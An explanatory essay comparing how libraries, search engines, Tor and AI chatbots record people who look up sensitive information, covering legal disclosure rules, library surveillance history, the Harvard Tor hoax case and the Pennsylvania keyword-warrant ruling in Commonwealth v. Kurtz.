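# Anonymous access to dangerous information through search engines, libraries, Tor and AI chatbots, and what account requirements change

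## What it takes to look something up without being identified

Anonymous access to information means finding something out without anyone being able to establish later who asked. Libraries, search engines and anonymising networks such as Tor have long offered some anonymity. Many people now use AI chatbots instead, which often require an account. This requirement reduces anonymity for people with an embarrassing illness or a political opinion that the government dislikes. It also reduces anonymity for people who want to build a weapon, which the police and the companies that run chatbots consider a benefit. The records each service keeps determine how much anonymity these people had before and how much an account takes away.

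### One question, four records

Suppose a woman hears that a dog on her street has died after eating something. She has a dog too and wants to know which garden products are poisonous to dogs. Any vet's leaflet would tell her. But someone who meant to poison a dog would type the same words, and she would rather not have to explain her search if the police ask about the neighbour's dog.

In a library, a reader can take a veterinary handbook off the shelf, read the page at a table and put the book back. That leaves no record, though a librarian may remember her face. If she borrows the book, the library's system links the title to her card, and she probably gave her name and address to get the card.

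She doesn't have to sign in to use a search engine, but her request still carries an IP address, the network address it comes from, which her internet provider can often match to a subscriber. Google's *Privacy Policy* lists IP addresses, search terms and the date and time of each request among the data the company collects. When someone has not signed in, Google stores this data with unique identifiers for the browser, app or device. The most familiar is the cookie, a small file that a website leaves in the browser and reads again at the next visit. Google can therefore link the woman's search about dogs on Tuesday to a search made in the same browser on Monday for a dentist in a particular small town, even if it doesn't know her name.

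Google tells advertisers that its server logs typically hold the web request, the IP address, the browser type and language, the time, and a cookie or advertising number that may single out the browser. It removes part of the IP address from the advertising data in these logs after nine months and the cookie information after eighteen. Google keeps queries that it has disconnected from people's accounts for "a set period of time", but doesn't say how long that is.

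Tor passes a user's request through several volunteer-run computers in turn. The website sees only the address of the last one, and her internet provider sees that she is using Tor but not what she is reading. No single computer on the route can see both her address and what she requested. She can still identify herself by signing in to her email.

A chatbot account creates the longest record. Under its *US privacy policy* (2026), OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, collects an account holder's name, contact details, date of birth, payment information, transaction history, IP address, device details and prompts. In some cases an outside vendor also collects proof of identity or age. If a user deletes a conversation, OpenAI removes it within 30 days, unless it has a legal, security or safety reason to keep it longer, or has already separated the text from the user's account to train models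 on it.

### How an identifier leads to a name

Most identifiers are useful to an investigator because they lead to somebody who knows more, even when they don't include a name. An IP address leads to an internet provider, which knows who pays for the connection, though the person at the keyboard may be that subscriber's lodger or a customer in their café. A cookie can't be traced beyond the website that set it, but it links separate requests, any one of which may reveal who the person is. An account usually has an email address behind it. The email provider has its own login records and often a phone number, and the phone company may have the subscriber's name. A card payment leads to a bank, which has to establish who its customers are under "know your customer" rules. An identity check, which usually requires a government document and a live selfie, gives the service provider the name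 directly.

A single link between an account and a person's real name is enough to identify them. If someone opens an account in a café under an invented name but pays for the subscription with their own credit card, anyone who can get the cardholder's name from the bank can identify them.

### Anonymous, pseudonymous and identified use

*Privacy Considerations for Internet Protocols* (Cooper, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2013), a guide for people who design the internet's technical standards, defines a person as anonymous when an observer cannot pick them out from a set of others who look the same, called the anonymity set. The larger the set, the harder it is to identify someone in it. Anonymity also depends on what the observer knows. To a website, a Tor user is one of a great many people, but the user's internet provider knows which subscriber is using Tor, and someone standing behind the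 user's chair can see exactly who it is.

Simpler definitions work better for comparing services. Use is *anonymous* if nobody, including the provider, can tie it to a person from existing records. It is *pseudonymous* if it is linked to a stable label, such as an account or a cookie, that is not itself a legal name. It is *identified* if the provider knows the person's legal name. *Traceability* is how easily someone can later tie a request to the person who made it. It depends on how many companies an investigator has to ask, whether they must answer, and whether the record still exists when they are asked.

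Reading at a library table is then anonymous, unless the librarian remembers the reader. Signed-out search is pseudonymous. A chatbot account could be either pseudonymous or identified, because a provider may ask for a name without checking it.

Using a pseudonym is less safe than it sounds. Cooper and colleagues point out that identifiers are unique by definition within their own setting, whereas names often aren't. A cookie can pick out one browser among the thousands used by people named John Smith. They add that a pseudonym protects its owner better when less personal data is attached to it and when the owner uses it less often and in fewer settings. By these measures, an account with three years of conversations protects its owner poorly, even under a false name.

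### Why removing the name is not enough

In 2006 the internet company AOL published three months of searches by about 658,000 of its users, with a number in place of each name. User No. 4417749 had searched for landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia, for homes sold in one subdivision, and for several people with the surname Arnold. The *New York Times* described how it traced these searches to a woman named Thelma Arnold, in a passage that the security writer Bruce Schneier reproduces (Schneier, in *AOL Releases Massive Amount of Search Data*). The reporters identified her from the searches alone, without a subpoena or an IP address.

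A service that has no accounts and sets no cookies can still recognise a returning visitor. Every browser sends websites details about itself, automatically or on request, such as its version, languages, time zone, screen size and graphics hardware, and a website can combine them into a "fingerprint". For *How Unique is Whose Web Browser?*, Berke, Bacis and colleagues (2024) collected 13 such attributes from 8,400 people in the United States. The combination of all 13 was unique for about 60% of them, while no single attribute was unique for more than 4.5%. The combination carried 12.1 bits of information. Each bit halves the number of people a visitor could be, so 12.1 bits reduce it by a factor of roughly 4,400 on average. A sample of 8,400 people could not have yielded much more than 13 bits.

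The 60% may not hold for a larger group, because the share of unique browsers tends to fall as the group grows. An earlier study of more than two million fingerprints from a French news site, which Berke and colleagues cite, found only about a third of them unique. Other work they cite found that half of the browsers' fingerprints changed in less than five days. A fingerprint is therefore probably a poor way to find somebody a year later, but a decent way to recognise a browser whose owner cleared the cookies that morning. It identifies only a device, which an investigator still has to connect to a person.

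What people write may now be the greater threat to their anonymity. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) studied 338 users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, who had linked their real identities in their profiles. They summarised each person's posts, removed names, handles and personal links, and gave the result to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent correctly identified 226 users (67%), and when it gave a name, it was right nine times out of ten. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars. These users had not tried to hide, and Lermen and colleagues expect most pseudonymous accounts to be much harder to identify.

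Their smaller test used partly redacted transcripts of 33 scientists talking to an AI interviewer about their research, which are closer to a chatbot log. The agent offered 11 names, and the researchers judged 9 of them correct, though they could not fully verify this. A patient detective could have done the same from the same clues, but would have cost much more than four dollars. That expense was the main protection for people whom nobody had a strong reason to look for.

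### Published facts and tailored help

"Dangerous information" loosely covers knowledge that would materially help someone hurt people or do serious damage, such as how poisons and explosives work, how diseases spread, how to break into a computer system, or how to find a person who does not want to be found. Much of it is in print because doctors, farmers, engineers and novelists need it too, so you can tell little about people from the topic alone.

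The handbook lists slug bait among the hazards to dogs, but the reader has to find the page, judge whether it applies and work out what to do. A chatbot can tailor its help to the reader's situation. If the woman tells it her dog's weight and what the dog has just chewed, she can get advice for that dog and ask a follow-up question when she doesn't understand the answer. A person with bad intentions might want the same kind of help with choosing between options, spotting mistakes and working out what to try next. Researchers call any extra help of this kind that people get from a chatbot, compared with a web search, "uplift", and they have run controlled trials to measure it.

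To get tailored help, people have to describe themselves and what they are doing, which makes them easier to identify. Pfitzmann and Hansen (2010) state the general rule in a footnote to *A terminology for talking about privacy by data minimization*: "all correct personal data help to identify". A four-word search query may reveal a town or a surname, while a long conversation can reveal someone's job, their family, the equipment in their garage and, most damaging for a person planning a crime, their purpose.

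### Who can obtain the record

In the United States, the legal process an investigator needs depends on the information sought. The U.S. Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records* lets the government use a subpoena to get a customer's name, address, session times, temporarily assigned network address and means of payment, including any card or bank account number, from a provider. One subpoena can therefore yield most of the chain of identifiers, and the government does not have to tell the customer. Other customer records, excluding the contents of messages, generally require a court order, which the government must support with specific facts showing reasonable grounds to believe that the records are relevant and material to a criminal investigation. Contents generally require a warrant. The statute still allows weaker process for some older messages if the customer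 is notified, but technology companies have commonly insisted on a warrant for all contents since a federal appeals court ruled on stored email in 2010.

Congress wrote this law in 1986 without chatbots in mind, but Pfefferkorn argues in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that it covers them, and that both the user's prompt and the model's reply count as contents. Courts have already treated search queries as contents, so on this reading a prompt gets at least as much protection as a search query.

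OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* (2026) similarly requires a subpoena or stronger legal process for account details and a warrant for conversations. The request must identify the account unambiguously, and the policy commits OpenAI to notifying the user unless the law forbids it or the circumstances are exceptional. Between January and June 2026, OpenAI received 620 government requests for account details, 146 for content and 28 in emergencies, according to its *Trust & transparency* page. In the previous six months the figures were 224, 75 and 10, according to its *Report on Government Requests for User Data*. These numbers are small for a service with hundreds of millions of users, but requests for account details nearly tripled in half a year. OpenAI (2026) also accepts requests from parties to civil lawsuits.

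A company can also disclose a user's data without being asked, whereas nobody at the library monitors what the woman reads. OpenAI monitors what people submit to prevent misuse, and its privacy policy lets it pass personal data to the authorities if it decides, "in our sole discretion", that someone has broken its terms. Google analyses content to detect abuse, including illegal material, and reserves the right to disclose data to protect the public from harm.

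### The claim that chatbots ended anonymous lookup

In many countries, people can now type a question into ChatGPT without signing up, as OpenAI's *The ChatGPT home page* explains. People often say that chatbots ended anonymous lookup because they require an account and search engines don't, but what this claim says about chatbots is at best partly true. The technology site Notebookcheck complains that most chatbot services make people create an account and log in, in an article about OpenAI dropping that requirement for ChatGPT.

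The claim about search engines is also doubtful. Searching without an account still left behind a cookie and an IP address. Police in Pennsylvania once traced a suspect through a search for a victim's address, using a keyword warrant, which requires a company to disclose who searched for a given term. Search engines and chatbots are also merging, since Google's search engine now has a conversational AI mode.

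Whether an account changes much therefore has to be settled case by case, with the same questions each time:

- Can a person get in without giving a name, and does anyone check the name?
- What does the service record, who holds the record, and for how long?
- Who can obtain it, and by what legal process?
- Does the provider watch what people ask, and does it act on what it sees?
- What does the person come away with: a fact that was already in print, or help with a task?

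## How libraries and Tor avoid keeping a record of the reader

Libraries and Tor protect readers mainly by not keeping records that an investigator could request. Confidentiality laws protect the records that remain, but most of these laws allow disclosure under a court order.

### Open shelves and loan records

Reading a book from the open shelves inside the library leaves no record, but borrowing it does, because the library wants the book back. After the borrower returns it, the library's software needs to keep the link between the book and the borrower's card only if the book is damaged or a fine is owed. Many libraries therefore set the software to delete the link on return. Traces may survive in backups, and some libraries let readers opt in to a saved reading history, which the police can also ask for.

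The American Library Association, the main professional body for US librarians, has pushed for this kind of deletion. Under its *Privacy* rules, last amended in June 2025, libraries should keep data about a person's use for "the minimum amount of time necessary" and make it anonymous when they can. The rules cover loans, questions to librarians and anything a reader does on the library's digital services. The Association's reason is that people who fear monitoring stop exploring ideas, a claim researchers tested after the Snowden disclosures about government surveillance.

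Forty-eight states and the District of Columbia have statutes protecting library records, according to the American Library Association's *State Privacy Laws Regarding Library Records*, and the attorneys general of Kentucky and Hawaii have issued opinions to the same effect. The statutes vary in strength. The Massachusetts statute, quoted in Nevins Library's *Privacy Confidentiality Policy* (2022), provides that records revealing a reader's "identity and intellectual pursuits" are not public records, so members of the public can't demand them under the state's public-records law. New York's statute, reproduced in SALS's *Spotlight on Privacy and Confidentiality of Library Records*, makes library records confidential, including those of database searches and reference questions, but a library must still comply with a subpoena or court order.

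A loan record in New York has weaker formal protection than a ChatGPT conversation, for which OpenAI requires a warrant. But the borrower is often better off, because the library may have deleted the record months ago.

Loan histories are private in nearly every state, but whether someone has a library card may not be. A public-records request revealed that Lisa Mazur, a state representative in New Hampshire, had no card when she won a seat on her local library board. She then proposed making membership confidential too. The bill passed the state house but failed in the senate, according to Brechner News' *New Hampshire bill would exempt library membership records* (2026).

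Privacy protection has a larger gap when the reader uses an outside service on a library computer. Nevins Library warns that it isn't responsible for privacy on outside websites, and the company behind an e-book platform or a chatbot may keep its own log. Legislators mostly had libraries in mind when they wrote these statutes, so many of them probably don't cover chatbot companies. The EveryLibrary Institute, a research group that supports libraries, published an analysis of how the state laws fit with AI tools in May 2026 (Price, 2026, *New Report From EveryLibrary Institute*).

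### When the government came for the names

The confidentiality rules grew out of a search for people who had read about explosives. In 1970, Treasury agents asked public libraries in Atlanta and Milwaukee who had borrowed books on the subject. They had no subpoena or court order, according to the Association's statement at the time, printed in College & Research Libraries News' *ALA Executive Board Warns Against Access to Circulation Lists*. Agents also asked about books on guerrilla warfare and books by Che Guevara, and many reportedly threatened subpoenas when librarians refused, according to The Harvard Crimson's *The Surveillance Scene Everyone Must Know* (1970). The Milwaukee library gave in after the city attorney advised that loan records were public, which helps explain why so many later statutes specify that they are not public.

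The agents wanted the names of everyone who had read about a particular topic, much as police do today with a keyword warrant. Such a list would have included quarry workers, chemistry students and novelists. The Association accused the government of turning loan records into "suspect lists". In July 1970 the Treasury Secretary, David Kennedy, barred agents from making such general searches, according to Today in Civil Liberties History's *ATF Agents No Longer Allowed to Snoop on Libraries*. The following January the Association adopted its *Policy on Confidentiality of Library Records* (1971), under which libraries should release names only in response to valid legal process, and should resist even that until someone shows good cause in court.

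Deleting a library's records does not erase what its librarians remember. The FBI questioned Zoia Horn, a librarian at Bucknell University in Pennsylvania, about an alleged plot against President Nixon's national security adviser because an informant had worked in her library. She cooperated at first, but later refused to testify at a suspect's trial and spent 20 days in jail, according to *When the FBI was secretly spying on people's library habits*.

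The FBI's Library Awareness Program also relied on librarians' observations. During the 1970s and 1980s, counterintelligence agents visited scientific and technical libraries, mainly in New York, and asked staff to watch for readers from the Soviet Union and its allies. The FBI argued that Soviet intelligence officers collected technical literature and recruited people there, but the literature was unclassified and anyone could read it. Librarians objected that the FBI was asking them to pick out suspects by accent or nationality. When agents approached a clerk at Columbia University, Paula Kaufman, a senior librarian, refused to help and later spoke out. The programme became public in September 1987, and the FBI defended it before Congress the next year. It's hard to say what the rules on records achieved here, because agents don't need the records if they can get a librarian to watch the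 readers.

In the 2005 Connecticut case, the FBI did want a record. It sent a national security letter to Library Connection, an organisation in Windsor that ran a shared computer system for about two dozen libraries. The FBI can issue such a letter without a judge's approval, under powers that the Patriot Act had widened after the attacks of September 2001, and the recipient usually may not tell anyone. *Browse free or die?* (Tuohy, 2016) reports that the FBI wanted to know who had been using a library computer at a particular time. The letter covered 45 minutes on one February afternoon and identified the connection by its IP address.

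Four librarians sued, and a federal judge ruled that the gag order violated their right to free speech. The government lifted the gag in the spring of 2006, a few weeks after Congress had renewed the Patriot Act without hearing from the four. It then withdrew its demand for the record. The librarians never handed anything over, and no court decided whether the FBI was entitled to the record. When Congress renewed the Act, it exempted libraries from these letters unless they provide "electronic communication services", which arguably describes any library where people can send email.

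### How Tor splits the record

Tor is built so that no single party has the whole record. Tuohy describes a search from a New Hampshire library computer that travelled through three relays, as Tor's volunteer-run computers are called, one each in Ukraine, Germany and the Netherlands. Suppose the woman with the dog looks up garden poisons through those relays, in that order.

Her browser wraps the request in three layers of encryption, one for each relay, which is why engineers call the method onion routing. The Ukrainian relay removes the outer layer, which reveals only that the rest should go to Germany. The German relay removes the next layer, which reveals that the rest should go to the Netherlands. The Dutch relay removes the last layer and delivers the request to the website address inside. The reply comes back along the same path. Each relay can identify only the computer before it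 and the one after it, as explained in *Anonymous Traffic Detection Based on Feature Engineering and Reinforcement Learning*.

| Who | Sees her IP address | Sees which website she visits | Sees what she reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her internet provider | Yes | No | No |
| First relay (Ukraine) | Yes | No | No |
| Middle relay (Germany) | No | No | No |
| Last relay (Netherlands) | No | Yes | Only if the website doesn't encrypt its pages |
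| The website | No | Yes | Yes |

An investigator tracing the request back from the website would need help from three volunteers in three countries, who probably kept no logs.

Someone who can watch both ends of a Tor connection can try to link a reader to a website without tracing the route between them. If a burst of data leaves her house and a burst of the same size reaches the website a moment later, and this keeps happening, the two probably belong together. The Tor Project, the nonprofit that develops the software, considers this matching outside what Tor was designed to prevent, and relies on making it rare. An observer who sees a fraction *c/n* of the traffic entering the network, and the same fraction of the traffic leaving it, should see both ends of only (*c/n*)² of the traffic. Someone watching a tenth of each would see both ends of about one connection in a hundred.

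That risk isn't spread evenly, because Tor keeps each user on the same first relay for long periods. In this example, nine users in ten would have an unwatched first relay, and the rest would be exposed on about one connection in ten. A government that can monitor large internet cables might expose more users than these figures suggest. But ProPublica (2015) reported that, in documents Edward Snowden leaked in 2013, the National Security Agency complained that it could identify only a "very small fraction" of Tor users.

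Signing in to an account undoes Tor's protection from the website, because the website receives the woman's username whichever relay delivers it. The website can then link what she reads to its other records of the account, including the home IP address from which she signed in last week. The same applies to a chatbot account. Proxy services pass prompts to a chatbot without the user's IP address, but they can't remove a name the user types into the prompt.

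### The Harvard bomb threat

At about 8:30 a.m. on 16 December 2013, Harvard's police, two university officials and the president of the student newspaper received identical emails threatening bombs on campus, according to *Harvard Student Charged With Making Hoax Bomb Threat* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts). The threat was a hoax, and Eldo Kim, the student charged with making it, had a final exam at 9 a.m.

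An affidavit by FBI agent Thomas Dalton describes how investigators found Kim. The emails had come from Guerrilla Mail, a service that provides temporary addresses, and the sender had reached it through Tor, so tracing them back led only to a Tor relay. But Harvard ran the campus wireless network, and its records showed that Kim had used it to connect to Tor in the hours before the emails arrived. Agents interviewed him that evening, and he confessed. Peacock, a legal commentator, concludes that Tor itself did not fail and that investigators identified Kim through the university's Wi-Fi records.

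Those records showed only that Kim had used Tor, not what he had sent. Others on the campus network could have been using Tor that morning for legitimate reasons. Tor has millions of daily users, but Kim's anonymity set contained only those using it at Harvard shortly before an exam. Without his confession, prosecutors would have had only a motive and the timing of his Tor use. They later agreed to defer the case for 18 months, on conditions that included home confinement, 750 hours of community service and restitution, The Harvard Crimson (2014) reported.

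The case suggests that Tor protects people poorly when investigators already have a short list of suspects, though people sometimes cite it as proof that Tor doesn't work. Kim's emails also gave the police a crime, a time and a place to start from, which they wouldn't have for someone who only reads about a subject through Tor.

### Estimates of illicit use

Tor's design makes it hard to count the people who use it for crime, so researchers have counted websites, searches and connections instead. They have focused on onion services, also called hidden services, which are websites inside the Tor network that conceal their own location as well as their visitors'.

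A 2013 count of onion services found that 206 of 1,171, or 17.6%, shared child sexual abuse material, and concluded that support for developing such services further should stop. *Investigating child sexual abuse material availability, searches, and users* (2024), which cites that result in its review of earlier work, surveyed about 177,000 onion addresses and found that roughly a fifth shared such material. It also examined 110 million search sessions on Ahmia, a search engine for onion services, and found that users were looking for the material in 11% of them.

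These surveys give a site that nobody visits the same weight as a popular one, and one operator can run the same site under many addresses. The search figure better reflects what people do, but it comes from one search engine and leaves out everyone who already knows which site they want. It also excludes people who use Tor to read ordinary websites, which is what most Tor users do.

Eric Jardine, Andrew Lindner and Gareth Owenson tried to include these users in a 2020 study. They ran a small share of Tor's entry relays and recorded whether each user visited an onion service or the ordinary web. They counted visits to onion services as probably illicit and visits to the ordinary web as probably legitimate. On an average day in an average country, about 6.7% of users were in the illicit group. The share was about 7.8% in countries that the monitoring group Freedom House rates as free and 4.8%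 in those it rates as not free. In *Which Countries Visit the Most Hidden Services Sites?*, Lindner defends the method by citing earlier studies in which much of the traffic to onion services went to drug markets and abuse imagery.

The Tor Project objected that news organisations and whistleblowing sites run onion services too, so a visit to one isn't evidence of a crime. This method would also have counted Kim as a legitimate user, because he sent his threats through an ordinary website. The average gives a country with a few hundred Tor users the same weight as one with hundreds of thousands. The 6.7% is probably best read as a rough estimate of the share of Tor users who visit onion services, and it could be too high or too low as an estimate of crime.

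Some critics think the percentage doesn't matter. Levine and Lynn (2020), in *Tor Hidden Services Are a Failed Technology, Harming Children, Dissidents and Journalists*, argue that onion services have given dissidents a false sense of security while providing a platform for child sexual exploitation. This is a serious argument for shutting down onion services, because a small share of users can do terrible harm, but it is a much weaker argument against letting people read ordinary websites through Tor, which doesn't require onion services. None of these studies measured how many people use Tor to look up information that could help them hurt someone.

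### The Kilton Library

In July 2015 the Kilton Public Library in Lebanon, New Hampshire, became the first library in the country to run a Tor relay. Alison Macrina, who founded the Library Freedom Project to teach librarians about online privacy, had suggested the relay after a training session there, and the trustees had approved it unanimously. The relay carried traffic for Tor users around the world.

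An agent at the Department of Homeland Security in Boston read about the project and emailed a colleague in New Hampshire, who alerted the Lebanon police. Officers then met city officials and the library's director, Sean Fleming. According to a police memo quoted in The Register's *Child abuse, drug sales, terrorism fears* (2015), the officers told Fleming that Tor would make it very hard to track people involved in child pornography, drug deals and terrorism. Fleming switched the relay off until the trustees could meet. The Department told ProPublica that its agent had only been sharing information and had not contacted the library or the Lebanon police directly. It added that using Tor is not in itself illegal.

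About 50 residents came to the trustees' meeting on 15 September, and those who spoke treated the relay as a question of free speech. Emails published by Motherboard show that Fleming had told officials beforehand that he still thought it was a bad idea. The trustees' chairman, Francis Oscadal, said, "With any freedom there is risk," and the trustees all agreed to turn the relay back on.

This relay can't have made much difference to investigations, though the police were right that Tor makes them harder. According to Privacy SOS, a civil liberties site, it was a middle relay at that stage, so the library couldn't use it to identify readers or the websites they visited. There were soon about 7,200 relays worldwide. By 2016 the library was also running an exit relay, the last on a route. That was a bolder step, because a threat or attack sent through an exit relay appears to come from the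 library's address.

The library also put Tor on four of its public computers, which mattered more to local readers. Kim had used Tor on a network that could identify him, but at Kilton the internet provider would see only that someone in a public library was using Tor. Tuohy found that the library couldn't say how many people had used it. One of them, a 65-year-old labourer named Robert Olcott, didn't want Homeland Security wondering why he was reading about drones. The police chief, Richard Mello, complained that Tor took those computers "off the radar screen".

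New Hampshire legislators then tried to put the arrangement into law with a bill to let public libraries run privacy software. It passed the house but died in the senate in May 2016, according to LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2016). The state's library association was among the opponents. Its representative told legislators that existing law already protected electronic library records, according to the Concord Monitor's *Proposed bill would make it clear that libraries can support anonymous online* (2016). He was also uneasy about a clause requiring libraries to notify readers before giving records of their use of the software to the government, since libraries don't generally keep such records.

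A reader at one of those four computers could look up almost anything without giving a reason. Librarians choose which books to buy, and libraries that take certain federal funds must filter obscene images, but the staff don't ask why someone wants a book on poisons. The American Library Association describes the profession's commitment as "providing access to information without monitoring its use". Tor relays pass along data that they mostly can't read, and they can't tell a worried dog owner from a poisoner. Neither service will refuse a request because of its purpose, warn anyone about it, or notice that a reader is thinking of suicide and offer help. A librarian who overhears something alarming can still call the police, like anyone else.

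## Google searches and the keyword warrant in Commonwealth v. Kurtz

A library can delete its record of a loan as soon as the book is returned, but Google keeps records of searches for much longer. In 2016 the Pennsylvania State Police used a keyword warrant to obtain such records and look for an attacker they couldn't identify. The warrant led to a conviction and, in December 2025, to a ruling in which the justices of the state's Supreme Court could not agree on whether a Google search is private.

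### What Google records

Google publishes a sample server log entry for a search for "cars". A single line records the search, the time to the second, and the searcher's IP address and cookie ID. If the searcher deletes the cookie, the browser gets a new one on its next visit, but the IP address may stay the same. Google would have a line like this for every question about garden poisons that the worried dog owner typed without signing in.

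If she has signed in, Google can also save the search to her account, depending on a setting called Search Services History, which Google is introducing in stages in 2026. According to Google's *Find & manage Search Services History*, the saved history can include her queries, the results she viewed, replies from the conversational AI Mode, images she uploaded, recordings of voice searches and places she looked at in Google Maps. Google's *Get started with Search Services History & Personalized Recommendations* explains that the new setting will be on for anyone who had the older equivalent, Web & App Activity, switched on.

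Account holders can choose how long Google keeps this history, including indefinitely. In 2020 Google made automatic deletion after 18 months the default for new accounts but left existing accounts as they were, Engadget reported. Someone who opened an account in 2012 and never changed the settings may have more than a decade of searches saved.

Switching the history off keeps new searches out of the account, but Google still collects data that it doesn't associate with the account. Deletion generally takes about two months, and copies can stay in Google's backups for up to six months. Google can keep searches for up to four years if it has already disconnected them from an account to train its AI models.

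Google does not say publicly how long it keeps its ordinary log of signed-out searches. The nine- and eighteen-month limits described earlier apply to advertising data. An investigator will probably find the whole entry within a few weeks of the search, but may not after several years.

These records can also point to the wrong person, as can an IP address. Google warns that an account's history may include someone else's searches if people share a device or use several accounts in one browser.

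### From a search to a suspect

At about 2 a.m. on 20 July 2016, barking dogs woke a woman in rural Northumberland County while her husband was working a night shift. A man tied and blindfolded her, drove her for about 45 minutes, raped her and left her in a cornfield less than a mile from her home. She couldn't identify him, and the police had no suspect.

Trooper Joel Follmer reasoned that the attacker had chosen the woman beforehand, because her house was in a small, remote development that few people would come across by chance and the man seemed to know that her husband was out. Follmer believed the attacker had probably looked her up online. On 14 September, eight weeks after the attack, Follmer applied for a warrant requiring Google to identify everyone who had searched for her name or address between 13 and 20 July, including in image searches and Google Maps.

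In the lone dissent from the Pennsylvania Supreme Court's decision in *Commonwealth of Pennsylvania v. John Edward Kurtz*, Donohue (2025) wrote that Google found fourteen matching IP addresses. The court's lead opinion mentions only two searches, both from one address. The Google reply that Donohue cites is dated 29 November 2017, more than fourteen months after Follmer applied for the warrant.

One of the addresses led to John Kurtz. The police put him under surveillance, and his DNA tied him to the attack. The police also connected him to other attacks. In October 2020 a jury convicted him of rape, kidnapping and attempts at both, involving several victims, and he received a sentence of 59 to 280 years.

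The search record made Kurtz a suspect, but it could not have been enough on its own to convict him, because it showed only that someone using an internet connection associated with him had looked up the victim. The DNA was much better evidence of who had attacked her.

### Whether a search is private

Kurtz asked the courts to exclude everything that came from the warrant. He first argued that people have a "reasonable expectation of privacy" in their searches. Without such an expectation, neither the US nor the Pennsylvania constitution requires the police to get a warrant.

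The argument conflicted with the *third-party doctrine*, under which people who voluntarily give information to a business can't expect it to stay private from the government. The US Supreme Court applied this doctrine to bank records in 1976 and to dialled telephone numbers in 1979. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court declined to extend it to phone companies' records of where a phone has been, partly because a phone generates those records without its owner doing more than switching it on.

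Justice David Wecht, who wrote the lead opinion in *Kurtz*, considered a Google search voluntary because people could instead look things up in a library or telephone a restaurant to book a table. He added that Google tells users in its privacy policy that it collects their data and will give it to investigators who have an enforceable warrant. On this view, the option of reading anonymously in a library weakens the searcher's claim to privacy, because the searcher chose Google for its speed.

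Donohue called this picture of life without Google "a fantasy", and asked how often anyone now sees a phone book. She argued that Pennsylvania had rejected the third-party doctrine in 1979, when its Supreme Court protected bank records under the state constitution. The court reasoned that modern life leaves people little real choice about using a bank, and that bank records add up to "a virtual current biography". She thought both points applied at least as well to searches. She gave the examples of a pregnant eighteen-year-old who isn't ready to tell her parents and a man looking for help with opioid addiction. She warned that people would be less willing to make such searches if the police could read them freely.

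Wecht read the 1979 decision more narrowly, as holding only that banking falls outside the doctrine. Donohue's reading seems better, because Pennsylvanians could have paid in cash or by money order in 1979 and the court protected their bank records anyway. She also replied persuasively that if Google promises in its privacy policy to disclose searches only when the law requires it, a user who reads the promise has more reason to expect privacy.

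Only three of the seven justices, including Wecht, supported the lead opinion's reasoning. Chief Justice Debra Todd, joined by Justices Sallie Mundy and Daniel McCaffery, upheld the conviction on a different ground. In her concurrence, Todd (2025) saw no need to decide whether searches are private, because the police had obtained a warrant and a state wiretapping statute appears to require one in any case. She concluded that the police had shown sufficient grounds for the warrant. Mundy (2025) wrote separately that she would agree with Wecht about privacy if the court had to settle the question.

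| Justices | Are ordinary searches private? | Did the police have probable cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Wecht and two others | No | Not decided |
| Todd and McCaffery | Not decided | Yes |
| Mundy | No, if the court had to decide | Yes |
| Donohue | Yes | No |

The conviction therefore stood by six votes to one, but neither reason for upholding it won a majority. Data Privacy + Security Insider, a legal blog, overstated the ruling when it reported that the court had found no reasonable expectation of privacy in such searches, under a headline suggesting that Pennsylvania police no longer need a warrant. Four justices did express that view of privacy, but Mundy's vote didn't depend on it, and the statute may require a warrant even if the constitution doesn't. The split still offers searchers little reassurance, because a lower appeals court had ruled against Kurtz on both points in 2023 and the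 Supreme Court left that result in place.

### What "unprotected" means

Wecht limited his conclusion to "general, unprotected internet use". He suggested that the answer might differ for someone who used a browser's private mode, deleted their browsing history, limited cookies or used a virtual private network (VPN), which hides a user's IP address from websites. He thus left open whether people who try to hide their searches have a constitutional right that others lack. Someone using Tor would presumably have at least as good a claim as someone using a VPN.

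Donohue thought the exception contradicted the rule. A person using a VPN still sends the search to Google, a third party. Private mode and deleting the browser's history don't help much either, since they remove the search from the user's device but not from Google's log. She compared the idea to a "subscription model of constitutional rights", and noted that nobody has to buy a burglar alarm to have privacy at home.

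When the police first ask Google for matching searches, they can't know which searchers took precautions, so they would have to obtain the records to find out whether they had needed a warrant.

### The other people who searched

Kurtz's second argument was that the police had no evidence that the attacker had used Google. Unlike an ordinary warrant, which starts with a suspect or a place connected to the crime, a keyword warrant starts with only a search term, so the company has to check the records of everyone who uses the service.

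In *Commonwealth v. Kurtz*, a brief for the Electronic Frontier Foundation and two associations of defence lawyers called the keyword warrant an unconstitutional general warrant (Mishkin, Crocker and Lynch, 2024). Before the American Revolution, British officials used general warrants to search wherever they liked for evidence of an offence. The American Civil Liberties Union and several library groups made a similar objection. One of those groups, the Library Freedom Project, had helped set up the Tor relay in New Hampshire.

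Innocent people had plenty of reasons to look up the victim's house. Donohue listed delivery drivers, utility workers, and friends and relatives trying to find it. She also pointed out that the suggestions Google shows as people type can lead them to run searches they never intended.

The prosecutors' side replied that this warrant was narrow, covering one name and one address over seven days. Google was the obvious company to ask because it handled about 89% of searches in the United States. Todd accepted that nobody had direct evidence of a Google search, but she thought one was likely because the attacker had evidently planned the crime and people use Google to plan almost everything. The law requires only a "fair probability" of finding evidence, and an officer applying for a warrant doesn't have to rule out every innocent explanation.

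Donohue found a flaw in this reasoning. A man who typed the victim's address into Google already knew it, and Follmer had suggested that the attacker followed her home. The attacker could have learned her husband's working hours by watching the house, but was unlikely to learn them by searching for her name. These criticisms of the affidavit are fair, although someone who knows an address may still want a map or a photograph of the house.

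The warrant found the rapist, but one success is weak evidence of how often keyword warrants work or how many innocent people they expose. Judges hear challenges to these warrants only when a search has produced something that prosecutors want to use. If ten other keyword warrants had turned up only relatives and delivery drivers, no defendant would have brought them to court.

The warrant probably intruded little on other people, since at most thirteen of the fourteen addresses police obtained were unconnected to Kurtz. A warrant for searches about a dangerous subject could produce a much longer list. Few people search for a particular house in rural Pennsylvania in a given week, but many gardeners search for slug bait. A list of those gardeners would resemble the one Treasury agents wanted from librarians in 1970.

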